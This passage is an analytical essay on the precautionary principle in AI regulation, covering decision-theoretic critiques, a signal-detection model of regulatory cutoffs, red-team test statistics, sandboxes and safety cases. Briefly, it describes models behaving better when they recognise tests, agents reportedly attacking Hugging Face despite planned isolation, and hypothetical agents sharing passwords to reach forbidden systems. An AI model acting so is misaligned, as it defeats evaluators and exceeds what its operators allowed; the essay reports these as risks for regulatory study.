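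Yet the same book has a more constructive chapter, *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, in which Sunstein (2005) proposed an *anti-catastrophe principle*. He suggested that regulators might do best to follow maximin when citizens face catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. His main example was global warming. He treated irreversible harms separately and suggested margins of safety for some lesser risks.

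Sunstein (2008) argued again in *Precautions & nature* that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, three years after proposing the anti-catastrophe principle. The two views are consistent because he was objecting to a principle that covers every kind of harm, while the anti-catastrophe principle covers very few.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, described the rule as "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, which the abstract in the journal version of *Maximin* softens to "not a good idea". He considered it attractive in four situations:

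- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst case is unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost is still very high.
- Nobody can assign probabilities.
- The distribution has fat tails, so that extreme outcomes are likelier than usual.

In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. Maximin is distinctively useful in the third, which is also the hardest to establish for AI.

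A year later, in *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein (2021) argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic. His tone had changed a great deal since 2003, but his position had changed much less, because the book develops an exception he had already made in *Laws of Fear*.

### Whether precaution forbids every option

The charge of paralysis, which resembles Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, applies easily to AI. If developers go ahead, they may lose control of a powerful system. If a government stops them, a hostile state may build the system first, or the next pandemic disease may go without a cure.

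Maximin avoids part of this problem because it compares the worst cases. A pandemic that kills 100 million people is less bad than extinction, so maximin would still favour restriction. The rule fails only when the worst cases are equally bad. This can happen with AI, because someone can imagine a route to extinction whether or not AI is restricted.

Gardiner's plausibility test removes some of these ties by excluding unrealistic threats, such as a ban on AI that leads to extinction through a long series of unlikely accidents. The hostile state is a harder case because the answer depends on what we fear from it. If we fear that it will dominate other countries, the result might be dreadful, but most people would probably survive, so maximin still favours restriction. If we fear that it will build the same uncontrollable system with less care, then extinction is the worst case whether or not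 our own government restricts AI. That threat is about equally realistic either way, so the plausibility test doesn't break the tie.

A government can break that tie only by asking whether its restriction makes extinction more or less likely, but maximin ignores likelihood. A defender of precaution can therefore use the plausibility test to answer the objection only when the danger from restriction is far-fetched. When that danger is plausible, the defender has a reason to prefer limits that also bind the rival state, as long as each side can check that the other is complying.

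### Peterson's proofs

The philosopher Martin Peterson argues more generally, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), that no version of the principle is reasonable for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. By "fatal" he means bad enough to trigger the principle. He proposes requirements for any rational decision rule and proves that precaution conflicts with them, using very weak versions of the principle that he thinks any supporter would have to accept.

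The first proof has a simple core, as Stewart (2025) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. It needs only two assumptions:

- **Precaution:** choose the option that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and if both are equally likely to, either is acceptable.
- **Covariance:** other things being equal, the less likely a worse outcome is, the better.

Suppose that two AI policies each carry a 3% risk of catastrophe. Under the first, there is a 2% chance that a billion people die and a 1% chance that everyone does. Under the second, these chances are reversed. The total risk is the same, so the first assumption implies that either policy is acceptable. This contradicts the second assumption, which implies that only the first policy is acceptable, because it is less likely to kill everyone.

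The proof is valid, but a supporter of precaution can easily avoid its conclusion by dropping the words "either is acceptable". Nobody who worries about extinction would be indifferent between these two policies. Stewart acknowledges that supporters may reject those words.

Peterson's second proof is more serious because it leaves the clause out. It has four assumptions:

- **Precaution:** if two options could have equally bad fatal outcomes, choose the one that is less likely to, provided that neither risk is negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
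- **Trade-offs:** if the odds of ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the odds of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable.
- **Order:** the decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the second assumption with a gamble that pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25%. If the chance of +10 falls to 15% and the chance of +5 rises to 35%, the average payoff drops by 0.5. If the chance of −10 also falls to 15% and the chance of −5 rises to 35%, the average rises by 0.5 again. Such trades also work in reverse, so better odds of ordinary benefits can make up for a higher risk of a fatal outcome. The first assumption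 rules this out, which is roughly where the contradiction comes from.

### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his assumptions. He first objected that the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover ignorance, where people can't make one. After Peterson (2017) defended the proof in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem narrowed this objection. He agreed that people could in principle rank likelihoods if they had more information, but maintained that they might never be able to compare the value of some outcomes.

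His second objection is much stronger. An outcome is called fatal because ordinary benefits can't make up for it, so someone who accepts the principle doesn't have to accept Peterson's assumption about trade-offs, and isn't incoherent for contradicting it. In his reply, Peterson concedes that the intuition behind the assumption is at odds with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, concludes that the proof only identifies where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

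The third objection concerns Peterson's definition of precaution. In the example, a nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can use one of two methods. To put figures on the example, suppose method Y would kill the team in one situation, which has a 20% chance. Method X would kill the team in eight other situations, each with a chance of about 5%, for a total of 40%. According to Boyer-Kassem, Peterson's definition is based only on the most likely fatal situation for each method, 20% for Y and 5% for X, so it favors X, which is twice as likely to kill the team. Peterson answered that it is better to merge the eight situations into one. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson had not explained why, and that the eight situations might differ in ways that matter.

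Boyer-Kassem is right that Peterson has not shown the principle to be incoherent. But his defence leaves supporters of precaution with a consistent position that few governments would accept. If no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, they must reject any AI system that makes such an outcome significantly more likely, even if the system would end cancer.

### Stewart's result

Stewart argues that the principle runs into problems even in most cases where people can't compare probabilities or values, although some supporters hoped it was safe there. One of his examples is whether to slow AI research, since slowing it might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

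Stewart's version of the second proof needs only two assumptions. The first is Peterson's precautionary rule, limited to options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each. The second is that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes and no negligible risks, the option that is significantly more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. These assumptions contradict each other because the rule forbids every such choice.

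The proof assumes only that people can pick at least one acceptable option from any finite list. They don't have to rank all their options or compare every pair of probabilities. The proof also seems to avoid the problem with the nuclear leak, because it counts all the situations that lead to the same catastrophe.

Because of this contradiction, a strict supporter of precaution has to deny that any benefit could ever justify a significantly higher risk of catastrophe. Anyone who accepts even one such trade needs a less strict rule. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reaches similar results for two other versions of the principle. Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, uses the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements to question how widely those results apply.

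### A two-step rule

Stewart also describes a less strict rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi and others had already studied. It combines trade-offs with precaution. The rule starts with all the probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and has two steps:

1. Keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of those probabilities.
2. Of the options that remain, choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

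Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a new AI system is dangerous between 1% and 20%, and a government has three possible policies.

| Policy | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −120 |
| Staged release | 70 | −200 | 67.3 | 16 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain maximin selects the ban, because in this example nothing can go wrong under a ban. The two-step rule eliminates the ban at the first step, since staged release does better at every probability in the range. Full release survives that step because it is the best option when the probability of danger is below about 3.6%. Staged release wins at the second step because its lowest expected value is 16, compared with −120 for full release.

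The result depends on the highest probability in the range. Once the probability of danger exceeds about 26%, a ban has a higher expected value than staged release. If any probability up to 50% were consistent with the evidence, the two-step rule would select the ban, just as maximin does. The result also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If both losses in the table were 100 times larger, a ban would be best throughout the original range. The rule therefore narrows the disagreement about AI to the size of the loss and the highest probability consistent with the evidence.

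A stricter approach by the philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverses the order: people first avoid catastrophe, then maximise expected value. In the example, this would lead to a ban. Stewart suggests that committed supporters of precaution may prefer this approach, while people who normally rely on expected value may find the two-step rule more acceptable.

Precaution may not need deep uncertainty. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that a better basis is *risk-avoidance*, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. If the danger in the table had a probability of exactly 2%, full release would have the higher expected value, at 78 against 64.6 for staged release. A government that weighted the bad outcome as if its probability were 5% would value full release at 45 and staged release at 56.5,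 and would choose staged release.

Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes avoids the dispute over whether the risks of AI are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, but raises another over how much extra weight those outcomes deserve. A healthy 20-year-old and a dying patient may reasonably disagree about that.

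## Weighing needless restriction against missed danger

A regulator can justify precaution without ignoring probabilities or giving extra weight to bad outcomes, because one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other. The regulator can restrict a technology that would have been safe (a *needless restriction*, or false positive) or permit one that is harmful (a *missed danger*, or false negative). Emergency room doctors make the same comparison when they accept false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing real ones.

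In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) turns the comparison between needless restriction and missed danger into a rule for AI regulators. The rule uses *signal detection theory*, a standard method for making decisions from noisy evidence.

### Where to set the cutoff

Suppose a regulator combines all the evidence about each new AI system into a single danger score. Harmful systems tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores are noisy, so some safe systems score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator chooses a cutoff and restricts every system that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful systems but also restricts more safe ones.

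The overlap between the groups depends on *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the evidence distinguishes harmful systems from safe ones. It is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe systems, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If *d′* is 0, the evidence is no better than a coin toss. In a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one safe system, the harmful one has the higher score 56% of the time if *d′* is 0.2, 76% if it is 1, and 92% if it is 2.

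The best cutoff also depends on the *likelihood ratio* of a score, which is how many times likelier a harmful system is to get that score than a safe one. Expected costs are lowest if the regulator puts the cutoff where

likelihood ratio = (chance safe ÷ chance harmful) × (extra cost of needless restriction ÷ extra cost of missed danger).

"Extra" means compared with the right decision about the same system. At the cutoff, restricting and permitting have the same expected loss, and above it restricting has the lower one.

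Kaivanto assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If safe systems score 0 on average, the standard deviation is 1, and a missed danger costs *R* times as much as a needless restriction, the formula for the cutoff becomes

cutoff = [ln(chance safe ÷ chance harmful) − ln *R* + *d′*²/2] ÷ *d′*.

With a 5% chance of harm, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of safety. If *d′* is 1 and a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, the cutoff is 2.944 − 6.908 + 0.5, or about −3.46. The table shows this result and three variations, all with a 5% chance of harm.

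| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a needless restriction | *d′* | Cutoff | Safe systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1 | −3.46 | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 times | 2 | −0.98 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.14 | 13% | 44% |
| Equal | 1 | 3.44 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

In the first row, only about one system in 4,000 would score low enough to escape restriction. The regulator might as well restrict at once, since almost no result could change the decision. Kaivanto derives the weak version of the precautionary principle from this reasoning. Regulators set a threshold for the chance that a result would change their decision, and stop waiting for evidence once the chance is below it.

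If a missed danger is only 10 times as bad as a needless restriction, the evidence matters a great deal. With the best cutoff, the regulator restricts 13% of safe systems and 44% of harmful ones. More than half of the harmful systems get through, but safe systems outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so a stricter cutoff would mostly catch more safe ones. If a needless restriction counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per system is 0.95 when the regulator restricts everything, 0.5 when it permits everything, and about 0.4 with the best cutoff.

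When the regulator would otherwise restrict almost every system, better science lets it restrict fewer. In the second row, raising *d′* from 1 to 2 spares about 16% of safe systems from restriction, while the regulator still catches nearly all the harmful ones. A developer who thinks the rules are too strict therefore has a good reason to pay for better tests.

The rule also explains why regulators shouldn't simply borrow the usual standard of scientific proof. Researchers in many fields accept a 5% chance of a false positive whatever the subject, a figure the statistician Ronald Fisher popularised in the 1920s as a convenient one. In the example with a *d′* of 1, a regulator who allowed 5% of safe systems to be restricted would catch only 26% of the harmful ones. That would be the best policy only if a missed danger were about six times as bad as a needless restriction. Kaivanto calls the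 precautionary principle a "patch" for this mismatch between scientific convention and the needs of policy, and thinks nobody would need it if scientists and policymakers all reported and used probabilities directly.

### Permission without waiting

In the last row of the table, where the two mistakes are equally bad, only about one system in 1,600 would score high enough for the regulator to restrict it. As in the first row, waiting for evidence is almost pointless, but here the regulator should permit the system at once.

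Kaivanto treats this result as a weak form of the innovation principle. In 2013, an industry group began proposing that EU institutions should "fully" assess and address the effect of any new rule on innovation. On a modest reading, the proposal only requires regulators to count the cost of needless restriction, which the cutoff formula already includes. The weak forms of the innovation and precautionary principles are therefore compatible. They apply at opposite ends of a range of costs, and in between the regulator should wait and monitor.

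That middle range shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. Suppose *d′* is only 0.2 and the chance of harm is still 5%. The regulator should then permit more than 99.9% of systems if a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a needless restriction, but restrict more than 99.9% if it is 40 times as bad. Two groups whose estimates of this ratio differ only fourfold would reach opposite conclusions, and neither would see any point in waiting. Kaivanto suggests that something like this happens when the public stops trusting scientists. People then act as if *d′* were zero, so their decisions depend only on how bad they think each error is and their initial estimate of the chance of harm.

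The model fails if either cost is infinite. Some people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad would restrict any system that has any chance of causing it, regardless of its score. But, as with Manson's catastrophe principle, the restriction might also lead to extinction. Both costs are then infinite, their ratio is undefined, and the formula gives no cutoff.

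This is why the strong forms of the two principles conflict. To use the model, a government has to assign extinction a very large but finite cost. Many people will find that distasteful, but governments already act as if the cost were finite whenever they spend money on anything other than preventing extinction.

### How well tests separate safe from harmful

Much therefore depends on the value of *d′* for real AI tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) weighs needless restriction against missed danger in the same way for tests in which a developer sends a model dangerous requests and counts the harmful answers. Kaur calculates how many requests in a row a model must handle without a harmful answer before a regulator should accept it as safe.

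Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests and an acceptable model to half as many. If there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur's formula requires about 790 harmless answers. If the dangerous model fails on only 0.01% of requests, and the acceptable model still on half as many, the formula requires about 79,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Tests of this size can be good evidence about common failures but are close to useless for rare, catastrophic ones.

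Skilled testers can provide evidence of safety with far fewer attempts than an ordinary test. Suppose a team of experts can get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary test for a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure doesn't help a regulator tell them apart. Companies that publish only how often attacks succeed therefore leave out what a regulator needs to interpret the results, which is how the success rate differs between dangerous and acceptable models.

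The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. A model that recognises tests can widen this gap by behaving better in them, which lowers *d′*, the measure of how well tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. For the worst dangers, regulators are therefore probably closer to the weak-evidence case, where small disagreements about the harm of needless restriction or missed danger can determine whether to restrict a model.

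### Naming the measure first

In Kaivanto's model, whether precaution is warranted for AI depends on the measure being considered, because the harm from needless restriction and the harm from missed danger both vary with the measure. The two questions therefore have to be considered together, though people often ask whether precaution is warranted before they discuss what to do.

Suppose a harmful system would cause a loss of 1,000. A ban would prevent all of it but would give up benefits of 100 if the system were safe. A missed danger then loses 10 times as much as a needless ban, so with a *d′* of 1 and a 5% chance of harm, the regulator should ban only systems that score above 1.14. Now suppose a short delay for testing and repairs would give up 0.5 if the system were safe and prevent a net loss of 500 if it were harmful. A missed danger now loses 1,000 times as much as a needless delay,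 so the regulator should impose the delay without waiting for the score. The threat and the evidence are the same in both cases, but at most scores they justify only the delay.

An assessment of a precautionary measure must also count any new danger the measure creates. When governments phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that did far less damage to ozone, or none. But some of these proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also added to global warming.

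A ban on AI could have similar side effects, such as pushing developers to countries with weaker rules. If these effects do damage of 50 whether or not the system is harmful, a needless ban causes a loss of 150, and failing to ban a harmful system causes a loss 950 greater than banning it. The cutoff rises to about 1.6, and the share of harmful systems that the regulator bans falls from 44% to 27%. Unlike maximin, the model can therefore be defended against the charge that precaution creates its own risks.

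Several measures may be justified without further evidence. Kaivanto would then compare their costs and benefits, including the cost of carrying them out, and choose the one with the highest net benefit. Combinations need their own estimates, because two measures may cost more or achieve less together than their separate estimates suggest. A regulator can also vary how widely a company may release an AI system, much as an environmental regulator sets a limit on emissions.

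### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which companies test new products on a small scale, for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first in 2016 and temporarily relaxed certain rules for participating companies. Kaivanto traces the idea to a 2012 American consumer-finance programme and reports that 142 sandboxes were active worldwide by 2024. In May 2024, the UK's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices, called AI Airlock.

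In Kaivanto's model, sandboxes keep a product in the middle range, where evidence can still change the decision. The limits on scale and time reduce the harm from a missed danger. The regulator also learns more about the product, which raises *d′*, and both sides get a better idea of the costs. When the sandbox ends, the regulator can permit the product, restrict it or ask for changes.

This account is incomplete because a smaller trial reduces the benefits as well as the harm. If a trial with 1% of users has 1% of the benefits and 1% of the harm, the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the loss from a needless restriction doesn't change. The ratio falls only if the harm shrinks more than the loss. That can happen if a small failure leaves enough people unaffected to help the victims, or if refusing the trial would also keep the product from reaching the market. In the first row of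 the table, cutting the harm from a missed danger to a hundredth while leaving the loss from a needless restriction unchanged would move the cutoff from −3.46 to 1.14.

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that sandboxes benefit the technology companies that take part. But after a decade there is little evidence on whether they are good policy, and none on whether the resulting innovations benefit anyone else.

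Kaivanto argues that sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them. For a system that reads X-rays, a regulator can list the likely mistakes and estimate their costs. Nobody can do this for a model that millions of people will use for their own purposes. Some will misuse it, by accident or deliberately, and criminals may combine it with other tools. A model that runs on users' own computers can also cross borders easily. Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox for general-purpose models, if one is possible, needs a different theory.

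*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) offers a possible alternative in which the regulator sets a quota on use and revises it as evidence comes in, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. The quota changes only with the regulator's belief about safety, so it may not require a full list of uses. But any such scheme depends on the system staying within its limits. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so planning a small trial may not limit the damage.

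The EU's AI Act originally required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole Union.

### Who sets the costs

Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every number in the model. A company has reason to exaggerate the benefits of its product, and a campaigner may exaggerate the danger. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates how likely or severe a catastrophe is. In the example with a *d′* of 1, suppose a missed danger is 10 times as harmful as a needless restriction, but the regulator believes it is 100 times as harmful. The regulator then restricts 88% of safe systems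 instead of 13%. If the regulator believes a missed danger is 10 times as harmful when it is actually 100 times as harmful, it misses 56% of harmful systems instead of fewer than 2%.

Weighing needless restriction against missed danger is also political, because it involves deciding how much different people's losses should count. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies can't decide what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation, which no major jurisdiction has yet held. In aviation, experts reached a consensus on a standard of one failure in a billion. Many uses of AI, such as emergency response, have no such consensus and no record of past accidents to base one on.

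According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This makes one death or serious injury roughly equivalent to $20 million in damage. But the definition includes no corresponding figure for the losses from restricting a safe system.

Estimates of harm based on isolated accidents will be too low if failures spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution in such cases.

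None of this is a good reason to avoid numbers altogether. A regulator who does not state a cost ratio still acts as if there were one, just as the 5% convention implied a ratio of about six in the earlier example. Publishing the ratio would at least let critics see which number they disagree with.

### The initial chance of harm

The more serious objection is that the model requires an estimate of the probability of harm before any evidence comes in, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst long-term risks. Kaivanto relies on the broad wording of the Rio Declaration, but the model leaves out the cases of deep uncertainty that many defenders of precaution care about most.

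The initial chance of harm can also greatly change how many safe systems the regulator restricts. When *d′* is 1 and a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, the regulator restricts nearly every safe system if the chance of harm is 5%, 31% of them if it is 0.1%, and 0.3% if it is 0.01%. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary at least this widely.

A regulator doesn't always need a precise figure, however. In the same example, starting with any chance above about 1.7% means restricting at least 99% of safe systems. If the experts agree only that the chance is between 2% and 20%, their disagreement makes almost no difference. But if their range is 0.01% to 5%, the answer depends on which figure the regulator uses, and the model gives no way to choose between the answers. The regulator then needs a further rule, such as the two-step rule Stewart describes.

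Other approaches build a range of probabilities into the regulation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines unacceptable systems by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It warns that a badly chosen set could give false legitimacy to weak standards, so someone still has to judge which distributions are plausible.

No one knows the true value of *d′* for catastrophic risks either. Doctors can measure how well a blood test works by trying it on people known to have the disease, but there is no collection of AI systems that have caused a catastrophe. Kaur recommends that developers try their tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that they often build such models but almost never publish the results. Such trials would show whether a test detects the ability, but not how often a model with that ability causes a disaster.

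Finally, nobody can estimate the size of a harm that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Grant and Quiggin that an analysis limited to known risks will make an unfamiliar option look better than it is if most surprises are unpleasant. This would justify a lower cutoff for AI than the formula gives. But some of AI's surprises could be new cures or inventions, so a regulator who adds a margin for the unknown needs a reason to think the bad surprises will outweigh the good ones.

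## What precautionary regulation of AI would require

A regulator who decides that an AI system calls for precaution has to choose a measure and decide who must supply the evidence and when the measure will end. The precautionary principle settles none of these questions by itself. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, reports that most experts don't think the principle calls for any specific measure, such as a ban or a reversed burden of proof.

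The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out six tests for precautionary measures. The Commission had hazards to health and the environment in mind, but regulators could also apply the tests to a frontier model.

### The Commission's six tests

Before the tests apply, officials have to identify a possible harmful effect, and scientists have to evaluate it as fully as the evidence allows. If serious uncertainty remains, whether to act is a political decision, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Officials may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research. They should consider the views of a scientific minority if it is credible. This matters for AI because few of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their biggest worry.

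A measure is *proportionate* if it is no stricter than the government's chosen level of protection requires. Regulators should not aim for zero risk, and they should consider milder measures that would protect people equally well. Suppose testers find that a model can attack other computers, but only when it has an internet connection. If cutting the connection would protect people as well as withholding the model, the regulator should cut the connection. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

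Proportionality is hard to judge for AI because the test requires a chosen level of protection, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that AI companies didn't seem to use such limits and instead defined unacceptable models by their capabilities. A capability limit might rule out a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, but it gives no figure for how likely anyone is to make one.

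*Non-discrimination* means treating comparable cases alike, and different cases differently, unless there is an objective reason not to. Two equally capable models should face the same rules wherever their developers are based. A stricter rule for models with published weights would pass this test, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Regulators also need a line to determine which models face extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful line as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Training cost is fairly easy to measure, but a line based on it would exempt a model that was cheap to train even if it had the same abilities as an expensive one.

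A measure should also be *consistent* with measures in equivalent fields where the scientific data are complete. For AI, this depends heavily on which fields count as equivalent. Most software needs no approval before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which also need approval in advance. A homework tutor and an agent that controls part of a power grid may run on the same model, so a regulator could find support for either requiring approval or not.

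The *study of benefits and costs* has to cover both action and inaction, in the short and long term. It should include an economic analysis where feasible, but the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations. This priority is less useful for AI than for a food colouring, because restricting a medical model may also lead to deaths.

Officials must *review* precautionary measures as the science develops. The Commission ties the review to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, so a measure stays in force while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept. For a frontier model, the evidence may stay inconclusive for decades, so the measure could become permanent by default, which is one of Bostrom's worries about a pause. A regulator can reduce that danger by listing the experiments that could lead it to change the measure and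 making sure someone funds them.

Finally, a measure may *specify who must supply the evidence*. European law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the companies that sell them show otherwise. For products that don't need prior approval, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allows regulators to shift that burden to the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

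The burden of proof determines both who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence falls short, and regulators can assign these separately. The case for making AI developers produce the evidence is strong. Druzin and colleagues take it from Judge Weeramantry, who argued in his dissent in a dispute over French nuclear tests that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. They add that developers should fully understand the threat from a product before selling it.

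No developer can meet that last demand today. A company knows how it trained a model, but not how millions of people will combine it with other tools. If regulators must rule against the company whenever evidence is missing, they will ban every model whose effects nobody can yet establish. A regulator can reasonably require evidence from every frontier developer, but rule against developers for missing evidence only in the most dangerous cases.

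### Six measures, from mild to strict

The table gives one possible design for each main measure, with a trigger, a standard of proof and an end point.

| Measure | Trigger | Who must show what | Standard of proof | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | A developer plans or runs a model above a set level of capability | The developer reports its plans, test results and accidents, but need not show safety | The reports are accurate and complete | Such models build up a long record without serious incidents |
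| Mandatory testing | Reasonable grounds to suspect a dangerous ability | The developer shows whether the model has the ability | The test detects the ability in a model known to have it | Reliable tests show that such models lack the ability |
| Staged release with monitoring and a working shutdown | Testing leaves a serious danger unresolved | The developer shows that it can notice a failure and stop the model | Successful trials of the shutdown, then no agreed warning signs at each stage | The model passes the last stage |
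| Licence that depends on a written safety argument | The model could plausibly cause a catastrophe | The developer shows that the risk is below the regulator's limit | High confidence, as a stated figure | Evidence shows that this class of model no longer needs a licence |
| Conditional pause | An observed warning sign that existing safeguards can't deal with | The government shows that the sign occurred, and developers then show that they have dealt with it | Credible evidence to start, high confidence to end | Developers meet the stated condition, or a deadline passes without renewal |
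| Prohibition | A catastrophic danger with no known safeguard | The government shows that nothing milder would work, and anyone who wants to lift the ban shows safety | Strong evidence to impose, stronger evidence to lift | Legislators repeal it |

The order is only approximate, because a six-week pause may burden a developer less than a licence that takes a year to obtain. A government can start with mild measures and add stricter ones later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each run, and perhaps eventually obtain approval. The paper argues that sharing the assessment would add little work because companies already plan and assess these runs carefully. Approval would be a much bigger change, since the regulator could refuse it or take months to decide.

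Mandatory testing requires somebody to decide what to test for. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A regulator who relies on companies' own lists may therefore miss dangers that no company thought of.

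A shutdown works only if the developer controls every running copy of the model. The developer could demonstrate this by stopping the model during real tasks, including tasks that involve many agents, and checking that no copy keeps running elsewhere. A model with published weights would fail this test, because other people can run their own copies.

### What a safety argument has to prove

Under the licence in the table, the developer has to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries have since adopted them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version for AI in which the developer identifies hazards, models how they could cause harm, evaluates the safeguards, and shows that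 the risk is below a maximum that the regulator sets.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" more fully than the method behind it. Most safety cases for AI are written around the time of release and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to start with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise they may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company was going to do anyway.

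AI developers may not be able to supply the engineering evidence that aircraft makers can. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI model's abilities can emerge unpredictably in training, and its risks change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. An approved safety case could therefore be out of date soon after the model's release.

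The standard of proof is also high. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. Being 95% confident in this part required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If confidence in each were 95%, confidence in this part would be only about 70%. A full safety case has many more components.

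Barrett and colleagues assume that the doubts about each component are independent. They suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But two arguments that rely on a model behaving honestly in tests could easily fail together.

Even 95% confidence in a safety case can leave a large risk. Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the regulator is 95% confident in the argument. Suppose also that the chance is 10% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then up to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is about 50 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A regulator who sets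 a limit on risk therefore also has to limit how much doubt about the argument is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues note that carmakers and aircraft software developers have standards for how much assurance is enough, while frontier AI has none.

### One model under two regimes

A hypothetical model called Heron runs a hospital's scheduling, records and supplies through hundreds of agents. In 2 of 200 trial runs, some agents share passwords to reach systems they were told to leave alone. Nobody knows whether this would happen in a real hospital or how much harm it would do.

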